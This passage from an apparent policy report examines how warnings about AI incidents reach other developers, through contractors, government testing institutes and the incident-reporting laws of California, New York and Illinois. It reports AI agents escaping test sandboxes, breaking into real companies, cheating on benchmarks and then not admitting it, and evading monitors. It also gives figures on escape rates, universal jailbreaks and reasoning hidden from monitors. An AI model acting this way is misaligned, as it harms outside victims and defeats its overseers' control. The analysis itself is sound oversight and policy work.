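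Most of the other cases involved the same contractor, Irregular, which tests models for several leading developers. In one of its scenarios, the fictional target company happened to share its name with a real website, and some models attacked the real site. OpenAI (2026) confirmed on 4 August that one of its models had done so, in an incident separate from the Hugging Face intrusion. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 also broke into a company during a test by Irregular, and Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that the developers blamed a "misconfiguration" involving the contractor.

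The incidents had a common cause that came from a shared supplier, as with the brittle pins in the diesel generators. Irregular puts the rate at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. At a rate of 1 in 20,000, a customer that ran 20,000 simulations would have a 63% chance of at least one incident. Once Anthropic had found its incidents, any other customer that had run many of the same tests had good reason to expect some of its own.

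Irregular traces the problem to a single scenario, but Anthropic's three incidents involved three different scenarios. The open connection was therefore a more widespread fault than the unlucky company name, and a warning about the name alone would not have covered two of the three incidents.

Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, reached the internet during a test by the firm Frontier Security and downloaded the answers, according to The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026). The incident did not involve Irregular or a break-in. *Kimi K3 Escaped Its Sandbox and Cheated the Benchmark* (Callahan, 2026) reports that Frontier Security blamed the model's lack of restraint, while UK AISI blamed the tester's set-up.

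The models' behaviour may have had a shared cause even where the security gaps they used did not. Several models looked elsewhere when they were stuck. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the intrusion. In two of Anthropic's incidents, Claude turned to real targets after failing to reach its intended one. UK AISI found that a faulty prompt had sometimes led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But some of its agents broke the rules even when they had everything they needed, so being stuck is only part of the explanation.

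Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real and carried on, while an unreleased Claude model stopped when it reached the same conclusion, though only after breaking in. In UK AISI's test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. These runs weren't fully independent, because some agents reused accounts and other material that earlier agents had left online. These results fit evidence from controlled tests that models from different developers behave this way, but at very different rates.

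The warning about OpenAI's software flaw helped Anthropic even though Anthropic's problem had a different cause. Anthropic found the problem by searching for internet access rather than for the flaw itself, which was possible because developers keep detailed records of their tests.

### Who carried the warning

In the developers' accounts, no regulator passed word of an incident from one firm to another. Anthropic says OpenAI's public announcement on 21 July prompted its search. Irregular heard from Anthropic and, two days later, told OpenAI about OpenAI's own incident at Irregular. OpenAI's announcement thus led, eight days later, to news of another break-in by its own models. UK AISI warned OpenAI privately, but it was reporting on a test it had run itself, not relaying another firm's report as a regulator.

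A regulator could have sent private warnings that the companies left out. That seems unlikely to have mattered much for Anthropic, which started searching two days after OpenAI's announcement. In Meta's case even Congress was unsure whether the government had heard. On 7 August Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to ask the company whether it had notified any federal agency, and if so, when. (Later sections cover OpenAI's notice to the EU and why California did not consider its incident reportable.)

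The established system for reporting software flaws worked faster. On 6 July OpenAI told JFrog, which supplied the internal service and could repair it, about a flaw that OpenAI's agents had exploited. This was 15 days before other AI developers heard anything about the models involved. JFrog later listed eight CVEs credited to OpenAI's staff (Willison, 2026, *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*).

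Publicity spread the warning quickly, but the first version lacked detail. On 24 July Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. The report and the finding about unsolved tasks both came out 36 days after the first announcement. OpenAI had reasons to wait, since it was still investigating and some of the flaws needed repairs. But it could have told other developers to look closely at impossible tasks without revealing how its agents had broken into anything.

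Publicity also depended on whether companies were willing to speak. Meta confirmed its case after Jyoti Mann reported it in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that the break-ins happened in May and that Google learned of them at the end of July. Google took longer than Meta to confirm its case, doing so on 18 September after the Wall Street Journal asked. Irregular had published its account in August, saying it had waited for "all relevant customers" to comment, although Google had not yet commented.

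Google argued that disclosure was unnecessary because Gemini had done no harm and had stopped each time it realised that the target was real. This argument has some merit, because Irregular had already fixed the connection. But a rival whose model had carried on after recognising a real target could have learned from a model that stopped. Under Google's reasoning, other developers would hear least about cases where a safeguard had partly worked.

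Some outsiders may now be able to spot patterns across companies. The research groups METR and Redwood Research reviewed the Hugging Face incident together, and Anthropic and UK AISI both planned to have METR review theirs. METR's role is a little like that of an independent accident investigator, except that it needs each organisation's permission to see the evidence.

### What an earlier relay could have changed

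A relay could not have helped in April, because nobody had noticed Claude's first break-ins. If Anthropic had been monitoring the tests as they ran, it could have told Irregular at once. In July, Irregular fixed the problem within three days of hearing from Anthropic. A similar response in April would probably have prevented Google's three incidents in May. This wouldn't have required a regulator, since Irregular knew who its customers were. A regulator would have been more useful for reaching developers that used other contractors or ran their own tests.

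A team at OpenAI saw unauthorised internet access on about 26 May. If the team had passed this on and someone had warned Anthropic immediately, Anthropic could have started its search up to 58 days earlier. Irregular might then have closed the connection before some of the other incidents, depending on when they happened.

The greater benefit in June would have been at OpenAI itself. The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A regulator with reports of both the May observation and the June alert might have connected them and asked why agents kept getting online. OpenAI's leaders could not easily do this because they lacked some of the information.

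But staff who thought the run could safely continue were unlikely to report it to a government. A duty to report harm would not have helped either, because nobody at OpenAI then knew of any harm to outsiders. The duty would have had to cover near misses and leave little to judgement, for example by requiring a report whenever a model reaches the internet from a test meant to be sealed. OpenAI would have triggered that requirement on 26 May.

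### The later disclosures

Such a rule could also produce a great many reports. In September outside researchers found that OpenAI's agents had spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages on public wikis and had attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software, in May. Later that month OpenAI and others disclosed that agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users and breached an Australian government website. In October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, checked its sites and found edits by OpenAI's agents. Like Anthropic in July, it found the activity once it knew to look. That month Anthropic also disclosed the visa applications described earlier.

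On 26 September, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of events. Mills's unnamed sources said these included both failed and successful attempts, and some tests in which staff tried to make models misbehave. Most had caused no known harm.

Few of these events can have resembled Anthropic's break-ins, because at Anthropic's rate of 6 in 141,006 runs, it would take about 470 million runs to produce 20,000 break-ins. Less serious behaviour is much more common. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to leave its sandbox in 1.5% of runs of a test that it could solve only by leaving, a rate that would produce 15,000 attempts in a million runs.

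A regulator could not usefully forward all of these reports to other developers. If it received 20,000 in a year, spending half an hour on each would take about six full-time staff, roughly what the NRC's reactor office used for its entire programme of generic communications in 2004. Four hours each is more realistic for a transcript with hundreds of steps, and that would take about 44 staff.

Developers could make their reports easier to use by grouping events before they report them. OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident identified four patterns: cheating to earn a higher score, persisting with seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. Another developer could search its own records for these patterns far more easily than read thousands of OpenAI's transcripts.

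## Do government AI testing institutes pass findings between developers?

In August 2026 UK AISI told OpenAI that one of its models had gone out of bounds in a test. UK AISI also tests models from OpenAI's competitors, so it could in principle tell OpenAI about a weakness it had found in a competitor's model. There is no publicly known case of a government institute privately warning a developer about a rival's model in this way. The institutes do publish some findings, and UK AISI has tested one company's model for behaviour it had recently seen in another's.

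UK AISI opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name on 14 February 2025. Its American counterpart, CAISSI, began as the US AI Safety Institute. NIST records that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It became CAISSI in September 2026.

### How a test of an unreleased model works

Both institutes rely on voluntary agreements. The American centre announced its first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. UK AISI has also worked with OpenAI and Anthropic, and its blog lists a research agreement with Google DeepMind from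 December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft from May 2026.

Testers can get much more access than paying customers. In 2025 OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some restrictions removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). OpenAI also switched off some protections so that testers could examine others separately. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access for both institutes, including records of weaknesses Anthropic already knew about and the scores that its *classifiers* (programs that detect attempted misuse) gave each attack.

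Testers who know how the defences work can find weaknesses sooner. But this knowledge would also be valuable to a competitor or a criminal, so a company has good reason to want strict limits on how the institutes share it.

The company whose model is being tested often hears about problems while the tests are still running. UK AISI and OpenAI met about once a week between May and August 2025, and Anthropic spoke to its testers daily at critical times. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) also lists national security partners and foreign counterparts as recipients of UK AISI's findings.

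The detailed confidentiality terms don't appear to be public, but the institutes' publications suggest what companies accept. UK AISI often names the models it tests, including some it saw before release. UK AISI's December 2026 report on monitoring also has results for a model identified only by the codename DERWENT, whose developer it did not disclose, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026). A company may therefore be able to have its results published without its name, though UK AISI could also have used a codename only because the model was still secret.

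The model assessments in CAISSI's recent news are all of Chinese models, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Anyone can download these models, so CAISSI doesn't need the developer's permission to test them or publish its findings. It does need the developer's cooperation for unreleased American models. NIST's list of the centre's tasks, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes voluntary agreements, unclassified tests and coordination with defence and intelligence agencies, but not telling one developer what the centre found at another.

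### The weaknesses found in 2025

CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. Its testers at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but then found that an attacker could get past those protections by also hijacking the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

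UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports about weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by changing how it enforced its rules or retraining its classifiers. By the end, UK AISI's testers needed sophisticated techniques to get past the whole system, and they set off many alarms while developing those techniques.

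The two institutes tested several versions of the classifiers that protect Anthropic's Claude. Their findings included a universal jailbreak. Anthropic responded by redesigning the safeguard's architecture instead of only blocking that one attack.

These examples show that when a government institute finds a weakness in a company's system, it can get that company to fix it very quickly. Other developers might also have benefited from hearing about the findings. The two flaws in ChatGPT Agent were specific to OpenAI's software, but any company with a similar agent could wrongly dismiss a software flaw as harmless because it hadn't considered what happens if someone hijacks the agent. Some of the attacks on Anthropic's classifiers were tailored to Anthropic's defences, but others were of general types that would be worth trying on other developers' systems.

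Neither company's account mentions the institutes passing these lessons to a competitor before September 2025, when both companies published them. Anthropic encouraged other developers to work with the institutes and "share their own lessons more widely", so it evidently saw sharing as the companies' job. After developing a classifier for nuclear misuse with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, it had likewise planned to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

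### How a finding could reach a rival

Suppose an institute finds a weakness in developer A's model. The table shows the ways this could help developer B.

| Route | Documented example | What B can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Private warning to B | None public | Possibly a full description |
| Test of B's own model | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Whether B's model has the problem |
| Public report naming the model | Mythos 5 incident, August 2026 | What happened and in what conditions |
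| Pooled report without names | Trends report, December 2025 | That a type of weakness is common |
| Public test or tool | SandboxEscapeBench, March 2026 | How to check for itself |
| Joint exercise with another institute | Test of OpenAI's o1, December 2024 | What the institutes publish |
| Advice to ministers | No public case that led to a warning | Nothing directly |

When a government institute finds a problem in one developer's model, testing another developer's model for the same problem comes closest to a private warning. In a July 2026 test, AI agents attacked real targets. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) attributed 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5, including an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project. Two months later, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out the same kind of attack in simulations more often than earlier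 OpenAI models.

The institute could do this without giving OpenAI any of Anthropic's secrets, because it told OpenAI about OpenAI's own model. This was also more useful than a report that a competitor's model had failed. Rates of misbehaviour vary so much between developers that, with only such a report, OpenAI would have had to run its own tests to find out how far the problem applied.

A tester can also pass a finding from one developer to another without publishing it. UK AISI was looking for universal jailbreaks at OpenAI in the same summer that the institutes were testing Anthropic's safeguards. If its staff learned a technique at one company, they could try it at the other, and that company would learn only that its own safeguard had failed. This may happen regularly, but outsiders would have no way to tell.

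In August, UK AISI also released its report on the July incident "so others can learn". In October, it published *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) to help others who do similar work. It described the changes AISI had made to its own tests, including tighter limits on internet access and monitoring during each run. Later that month, 87 days after the discovery, AISI (2026) published an investigation into why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. Anthropic ran a separate analysis.

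These publications reached every developer at once, including any that had no agreement with UK AISI. The incident report was probably the most urgent, because it describes allowing open internet access and switching off filters against hacking as common practice in tests of this kind. Other testers could check their own set-ups without waiting for the October investigation.

### Seeing several models at once

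An institute that tests several companies' models can tell whether a problem is specific to one model or common to many, as the outside researchers did with the two chatbot jailbreaks.

UK AISI published a finding of this kind on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The institute had found cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. According to Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026), all five models cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

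Suppose a developer starts with no idea how common a weakness is, so that every share of models from 0% to 100% seems equally likely. After finding the weakness in k out of n models, it should put the chance of finding it in the next one at:

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

Under Laplace's rule of succession, a developer that has seen its one model cheat would put the chance that the next model cheats at 2/3, or 67%. An institute that has seen five out of five models cheat would put it at 6/7, or 86%. The rule treats the models as a random sample, which they aren't, but it shows why an institute can be more confident than any single developer that a problem is general.

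UK AISI did not act on its own finding quickly enough. In one test described in its post, staff had accidentally made the task impossible. The model responded by running code on an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's testing systems, and set off a security alert. The July incident began four days after that post, in similar conditions. Four days is a short time to change a testing programme, but staff must have known about the earlier alert for longer.

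### Pooled reports

UK AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, combined two years of tests on more than 30 AI systems. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the results were aggregated to show general trends. A UK government press release reports that testers found a way around every system's safeguards, and that the level of protection varied between companies. The time they needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement.

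Aggregated results protect each company, but they are a weak warning. If testers could break every system, a developer should expect that they could break its own, but it probably knew this already. A developer with weak safeguards learns that protection varies, but not what the stronger companies did differently. That finding could be more useful to a company that UK AISI had tested, because it could compare its own private result with the aggregated ones.

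UK AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2 December 2026) is more specific. It draws on the institute's pre-release tests of models to assess whether a monitor can still catch an AI agent that does something wrong. It reports that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some of them faster than the researchers had expected.

One test asked models to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but couldn't read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it made, and DERWENT did so in 32%, according to 凤凰网科技. Earlier models did so in less than 15%. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of its runs, so it escaped unnoticed in only about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

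Another test measured how hard a problem a model can solve without writing down its reasoning. GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best earlier model. This matters because many monitors work by reading a model's written reasoning.

A developer could act on these results even if UK AISI had never tested its models. Taylor and colleagues note that using one language model to monitor another is now common, so the method could fail at many companies for the same reason. Those companies could test their own monitors in the same way without knowing who made DERWENT. UK AISI had already published general lessons in July 2026 from testing the internal monitors of several AI companies.

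### Public tests and joint exercises

UK AISI also publishes tests and tools that developers can use. In March 2026 it released SandboxEscapeBench, which measures whether AI agents can break out of a sandbox. Any developer could have run it four months before the summer's incidents became public. But it would not have revealed Anthropic's problem, because Claude didn't need to break out of anything.

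*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) gives the method for a different test, along with results for four named models. In the test, a model works as a research assistant in a simulated AI company, and testers check whether it sabotages safety research. Other developers can copy the idea, although models may behave better if they recognise a published test. Souly and colleagues also checked whether the models could tell a test from real use.

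Joint research with one company can produce a public warning for every developer. In October 2025, UK AISI, Anthropic and Britain's Alan Turing Institute published evidence that sabotaging a model by tampering with its training data may be easier than people had thought. The risk applies to training in general, so Anthropic could publish the finding without admitting to a particular flaw in Claude.

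The institutes also share findings with each other. Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and to share access and research. They tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release that year, and jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 in 2026. They also belong to a network that includes Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. AISI (2026) reports that the network completed its first guidance on good testing practice in July.

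Institutes that share findings with each other are more likely to notice a problem common to several developers. But the finding stays inside government unless the institutes publish it or contact the developers.

### What happens if a company withdraws

An institute that warns a company's rivals risks losing access to that company's models. Suppose that testing one company reveals 12 weaknesses a year, and that one of them also exists at four rivals. Warning the rivals could get four more weaknesses fixed. But if the first company then refuses tests for a year, the institute misses 12. If all weaknesses are equally serious, the warning does more good than harm only if the chance of this is below 4/12, or about 33%. If all five companies withdrew together because they feared similar treatment, the institute would miss 60, and the chance would have to be below about 7%. (These numbers are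 invented, and a single very dangerous weakness could easily justify a larger risk.)

In September 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). This was only weeks after UK AISI had publicly reported what Mythos 5 did in its tests.

There is little evidence that Anthropic was punishing the institute. Anthropic gave no public reason. One possible reason is that it had limited Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations, though Ticong points out that Mythos 5 had a similar restriction and UK AISI still tested it. Anthropic may also have worried about the security of UK AISI's tests, since the institute had paused its riskiest ones and didn't resume most of its work until about the start of October. The December report includes results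 from a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, so the break was short.

A company can decline to take part at any time, and an institute's staff must know this when they decide whom to tell about a problem. They have less to fear from publishing results with the company's agreement, or from testing a rival's model for the same problem, than from privately warning other developers. That may be why nearly all the public examples are of the first two kinds.

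The commitments in the White House accord of September 2026 are voluntary too, so they don't remove this problem. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An auditor with several clients could notice weaknesses they share, as the testing contractor Irregular did, but it would presumably need their permission to tell anyone.

Britain is also relying on cooperation for now. The prime minister promised in September 2026 to work towards principles and standards for the most capable AI systems. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute wants to help develop shared good practice, which could later inform formal technical standards, but is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". A lesson from one company's tests could reach the others this way as general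 advice, though probably much later than a direct warning would.

A law that gave the institutes a right to test models would let them warn a developer's rivals without fear of losing access. But a company that expected its weaknesses to reach competitors might provide little beyond the model itself. The 2025 work also depended on custom set-ups, frequent meetings and internal documents, which OpenAI and Anthropic provided voluntarily.

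## AI incident reports in California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires frontier developers to report the worst AI incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will impose similar duties from the start of 2027. But SB 53 doesn't make anyone responsible for warning other developers. They will normally see only anonymised totals, often more than six months after the incident.

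### What California developers must report

The reports go to Cal OES, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which also deals with earthquakes and wildfires. SB 53 defines a *critical safety incident* as any of the following:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
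- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of the listed kinds, such as help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack carried out without meaningful human oversight. Of the four reporting categories, only the one about deception can cover a near miss, because the other three require harm.

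Under section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code, which Counsel Stack reproduces, a developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to Cal OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. That notice doesn't have to go to Cal OES, so the office best placed to spot a pattern could hear about the most dangerous incidents two weeks after the police do.

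SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report incidents, whatever its revenue. CalMatters (2025) describes the law as targeting only companies with $500 million in annual revenue, but only some of its duties are limited to those companies.

The report only has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. It doesn't have to explain the cause or the fix, both of which a nuclear plant must describe in its written report. Developers who learn more later may amend their report but don't have to. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) adds that state laws don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. Cal OES could therefore receive a report on time about an agent that hurt someone and still not know a year later whether the model,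 its harness or a contractor's test was at fault.

### Who can receive the reports

Section 22757.13 requires Cal OES to review developers' reports. Cal OES or the state attorney general may choose to send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies", but the section does not list other developers as recipients. Officials must "strongly consider" the risks that sharing poses to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's own cybersecurity.

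Competitors, journalists and safety researchers can't get the reports by requesting them either, because SB 53 exempts the reports from the California Public Records Act. Before 2019, a US company that wanted to know about incidents with surgical staplers could at least file a freedom of information request.

Cal OES might still be able to warn developers in its own words. An exemption from a records law lets an agency refuse a request, but doesn't necessarily stop it from publishing a general notice, such as advice to check whether a test environment has an internet connection. A cautious lawyer could object that the legislature listed the permitted recipients and left developers out. The safest notice would therefore contain nothing from any particular report, but it would also be less useful.

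The omission fits SB 53's purpose. The law's findings, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), say incident reporting helps government monitor, assess and respond to threats. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, likewise describes the law as a way to generate evidence for future policy. Legislators can learn a lot about whether AI needs stricter rules from a short confidential report, but engineers looking for the same fault in another model need more detail, and sooner.

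A Carnegie analysis lists the triage of incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. Cal OES could use its discretion over triage to ask, for each report, whether other developers might have the same problem. It already has some relevant experience. Its cybersecurity centre runs the AI reporting portal, and Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page invites the state's public bodies, including local and tribal governments but not AI developers, to join a national centre that shares information about cyber threats.

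Cal OES also receives confidential summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from large developers' internal use of their models. These are the documents most likely to mention near misses that were too minor to report as incidents, such as a model nearly escaping from a company's systems. But Cal OES must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the provision that lets officials send incident reports to the governor and others doesn't cover them.

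In future, some reports may not reach California. Cal OES can designate a federal reporting standard that is at least as strict as the state's, and developers can then choose to follow it instead, even if it doesn't require them to report to California. This would spare companies from reporting the same incident twice, but any warning to the industry would depend on the federal recipient.

### The yearly report

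From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed since the previous report. It must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The public will presumably be able to read the report, because the State of California's online list of agency reports has a column for a link to each one.

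A yearly report is slow. Suppose incidents are spread evenly over the year, developers take the full 15 days to report them, and Cal OES takes 30 days (an invented figure) to review each report. The average time from discovery to publication would then be about 228 days, and the longest about 410. By comparison, the NRC sent every plant a usable description within 31 days after the fault at Byron.

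Aggregation may be a bigger problem than delay. In the earlier invented example, a detailed report raised a developer's estimate of its own risk by 10 percentage points, which made a check costing $50,000 worth $100,000. Suppose the developer instead reads only that someone had a "loss of control" incident, which could mean any of 20 equally likely failures. Its estimate for each failure rises by about half a point on average, so each $50,000 check is worth only about $5,000, and the developer would rationally run none of them.

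Cal OES could include more detail, such as the type of test and the missing safeguard, without naming the company. But there are few frontier developers, so the details could reveal which one was involved, especially if the incident had already been in the news. Officials who must protect trade secrets and anonymity have good reason to leave such details out.

The totals could still be useful. A developer that believed serious incidents never happened would learn otherwise from a report of five, and repeated incidents during internal use might persuade it to review its own tests. But the first report may contain very little. Fischer and Presta wrote at the end of November 2026 that no AI breakout had clearly met the threshold.

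### Why the Hugging Face intrusion fell below the threshold

State officials said the intrusion by OpenAI's agents didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. This fits the law's definition, because although OpenAI lost control of its agents, nobody died or was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

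The deception category is harder to rule out. The agents got past OpenAI's controls, and the test was designed to measure hacking, not whether they would deceive their developer. But the category in SB 53 applies only if a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer, and it isn't clear that the agents deceived OpenAI rather than working around its controls. The episode would also have to demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A developer could reasonably argue that it didn't, and the developer makes the first decision about whether to report.

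Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed the original bill, SB 1047. Newsom vetoed it in 2024, writing that it could restrict large companies' AI development at the expense of innovation. SB 1047 would have required developers to report incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting without a user's request or a critical failure of controls. OpenAI's incident would have been much more likely to qualify under that bill.

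Wiener's criticism of the threshold is therefore fair. But SB 1047 would have required developers to report incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours, so a lower threshold alone would not have put those reports in competitors' hands. A lower threshold would also have produced more reports, which helps only if the state has enough staff to sort them.

California sued OpenAI in November over the incident that the company had no clear duty to report. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed the company, according to Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices.

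Other developers may learn something from the lawsuit, since court filings are usually public and can contain more detail than an SB 53 report. But they could wait years for the evidence. A lawsuit also gives companies a reason to say as little as possible about incidents they don't have to report. The attorney general also enforces SB 53's penalties, according to the law firm Sidley's summary of the bill. Cal OES could share an incident report with the attorney general's office as an "appropriate" state agency.

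### Proposals to widen the law

In August 2026, OpenAI called for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had opposed the law before it passed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Expanding the safeguards would not automatically allow competitors to receive incident reports.

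On 18 September, Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026), which told state agencies to recommend changes to the law by 16 November. One change it listed was to extend the definition of critical safety incidents to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently disclosed. The order also covered a "kill switch" for frontier models, independent checks of companies' safety documents, and independent organisations working inside the laboratories. It did not cover how to pass lessons from one laboratory to another, although the agencies could suggest other changes.

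A wider definition would help mainly if it caught events early. The table applies the two deadlines to events that OpenAI's staff noticed in 2026, assuming each had been reportable.

| What OpenAI's staff noticed | Report due after 15 days | Report due after 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised internet access, about 26 May | 10 June | 29 May |
| Security alert, 27 June | 12 July | 30 June |
| Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, 20 July | 4 August | 23 July |

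A government would not have passed on news of the July discovery any faster than OpenAI announced it publicly. Anthropic had already searched its own tests and published the results by the time the 15-day deadline expired. The deadline could have mattered more for the June alert. A report within 72 hours would have arrived more than a week before the break-in, but a report at the 15-day deadline, 12 July, might have arrived after the break-in had begun.

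Even under Newsom's wording, OpenAI might not have had to report the June alert, because its staff had not thought it serious enough to stop the run. A law that covers only confirmed break-ins by AI agents would not apply to either early sign.

The agencies' recommendations came out on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists wider incident reporting, state safety standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout a model's development, and the power to order an emergency shutdown among them. Wider reporting would give Cal OES more information, but the state standards could do more for other developers, because California could turn the lesson of one company's incident into a rule for all of them. That would be closer to the FAA rewriting its certification rules than to a warning, and would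 probably be slow.

Independent testing organisations that work for several developers could pass on lessons sooner, if their clients allow it. California has until May 2027 to set criteria for approving such organisations.

All of this depends on the next governor and the legislature. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January.

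### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois largely copied California's threshold but shortened the deadline.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 |
| Reporting duty begins | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027 |
| What developers must report | Critical safety incidents | Essentially the same | Essentially the same |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
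| Yearly follow-up | Anonymised state report | Reports by the state's new AI office | Independent audits from 2028 |

With a 72-hour deadline, the state learns of an incident sooner, but the developer often won't know the cause by then. Companies that use a different model need to know the cause. The shorter deadline is therefore most useful if the state also asks for a fuller account later, as the NRC does with its written event reports.

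New York's RAISE Act created a body called DIGIT to both monitor incidents and enforce the rules. Matias and Zhang argue that the act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting. Having one body do both jobs could easily make this worse, because companies are less candid with a body that can fine them.

Matias and Zhang also point out that developers can't always see what happens to models that anyone can download. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on ordinary local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. If criminals released such a worm, the model's developer might be among the last to find out. Because a law that relies on the developer to report would then fail at the first step, Matias and Zhang want duties that also cover the companies that deploy a model.

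The law firm Morrison Foerster reported in July 2026 that Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. These audits could reveal problems that never met the threshold for an incident report. But an audit helps a competitor only if the auditor publishes the finding or applies the lesson to another client.

GovAI's review found that state and EU rules don't reliably make companies across the industry safer after one company has an incident. All three state laws have this weakness, and receiving reports 12 days earlier won't fix it.

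### One report in three states

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a developer discovers that its agent escaped from a test, broke into a hospital's computers and injured a patient by interrupting their treatment. This happened because a testing contractor had left an internet connection open, and two rival developers use the same contractor.

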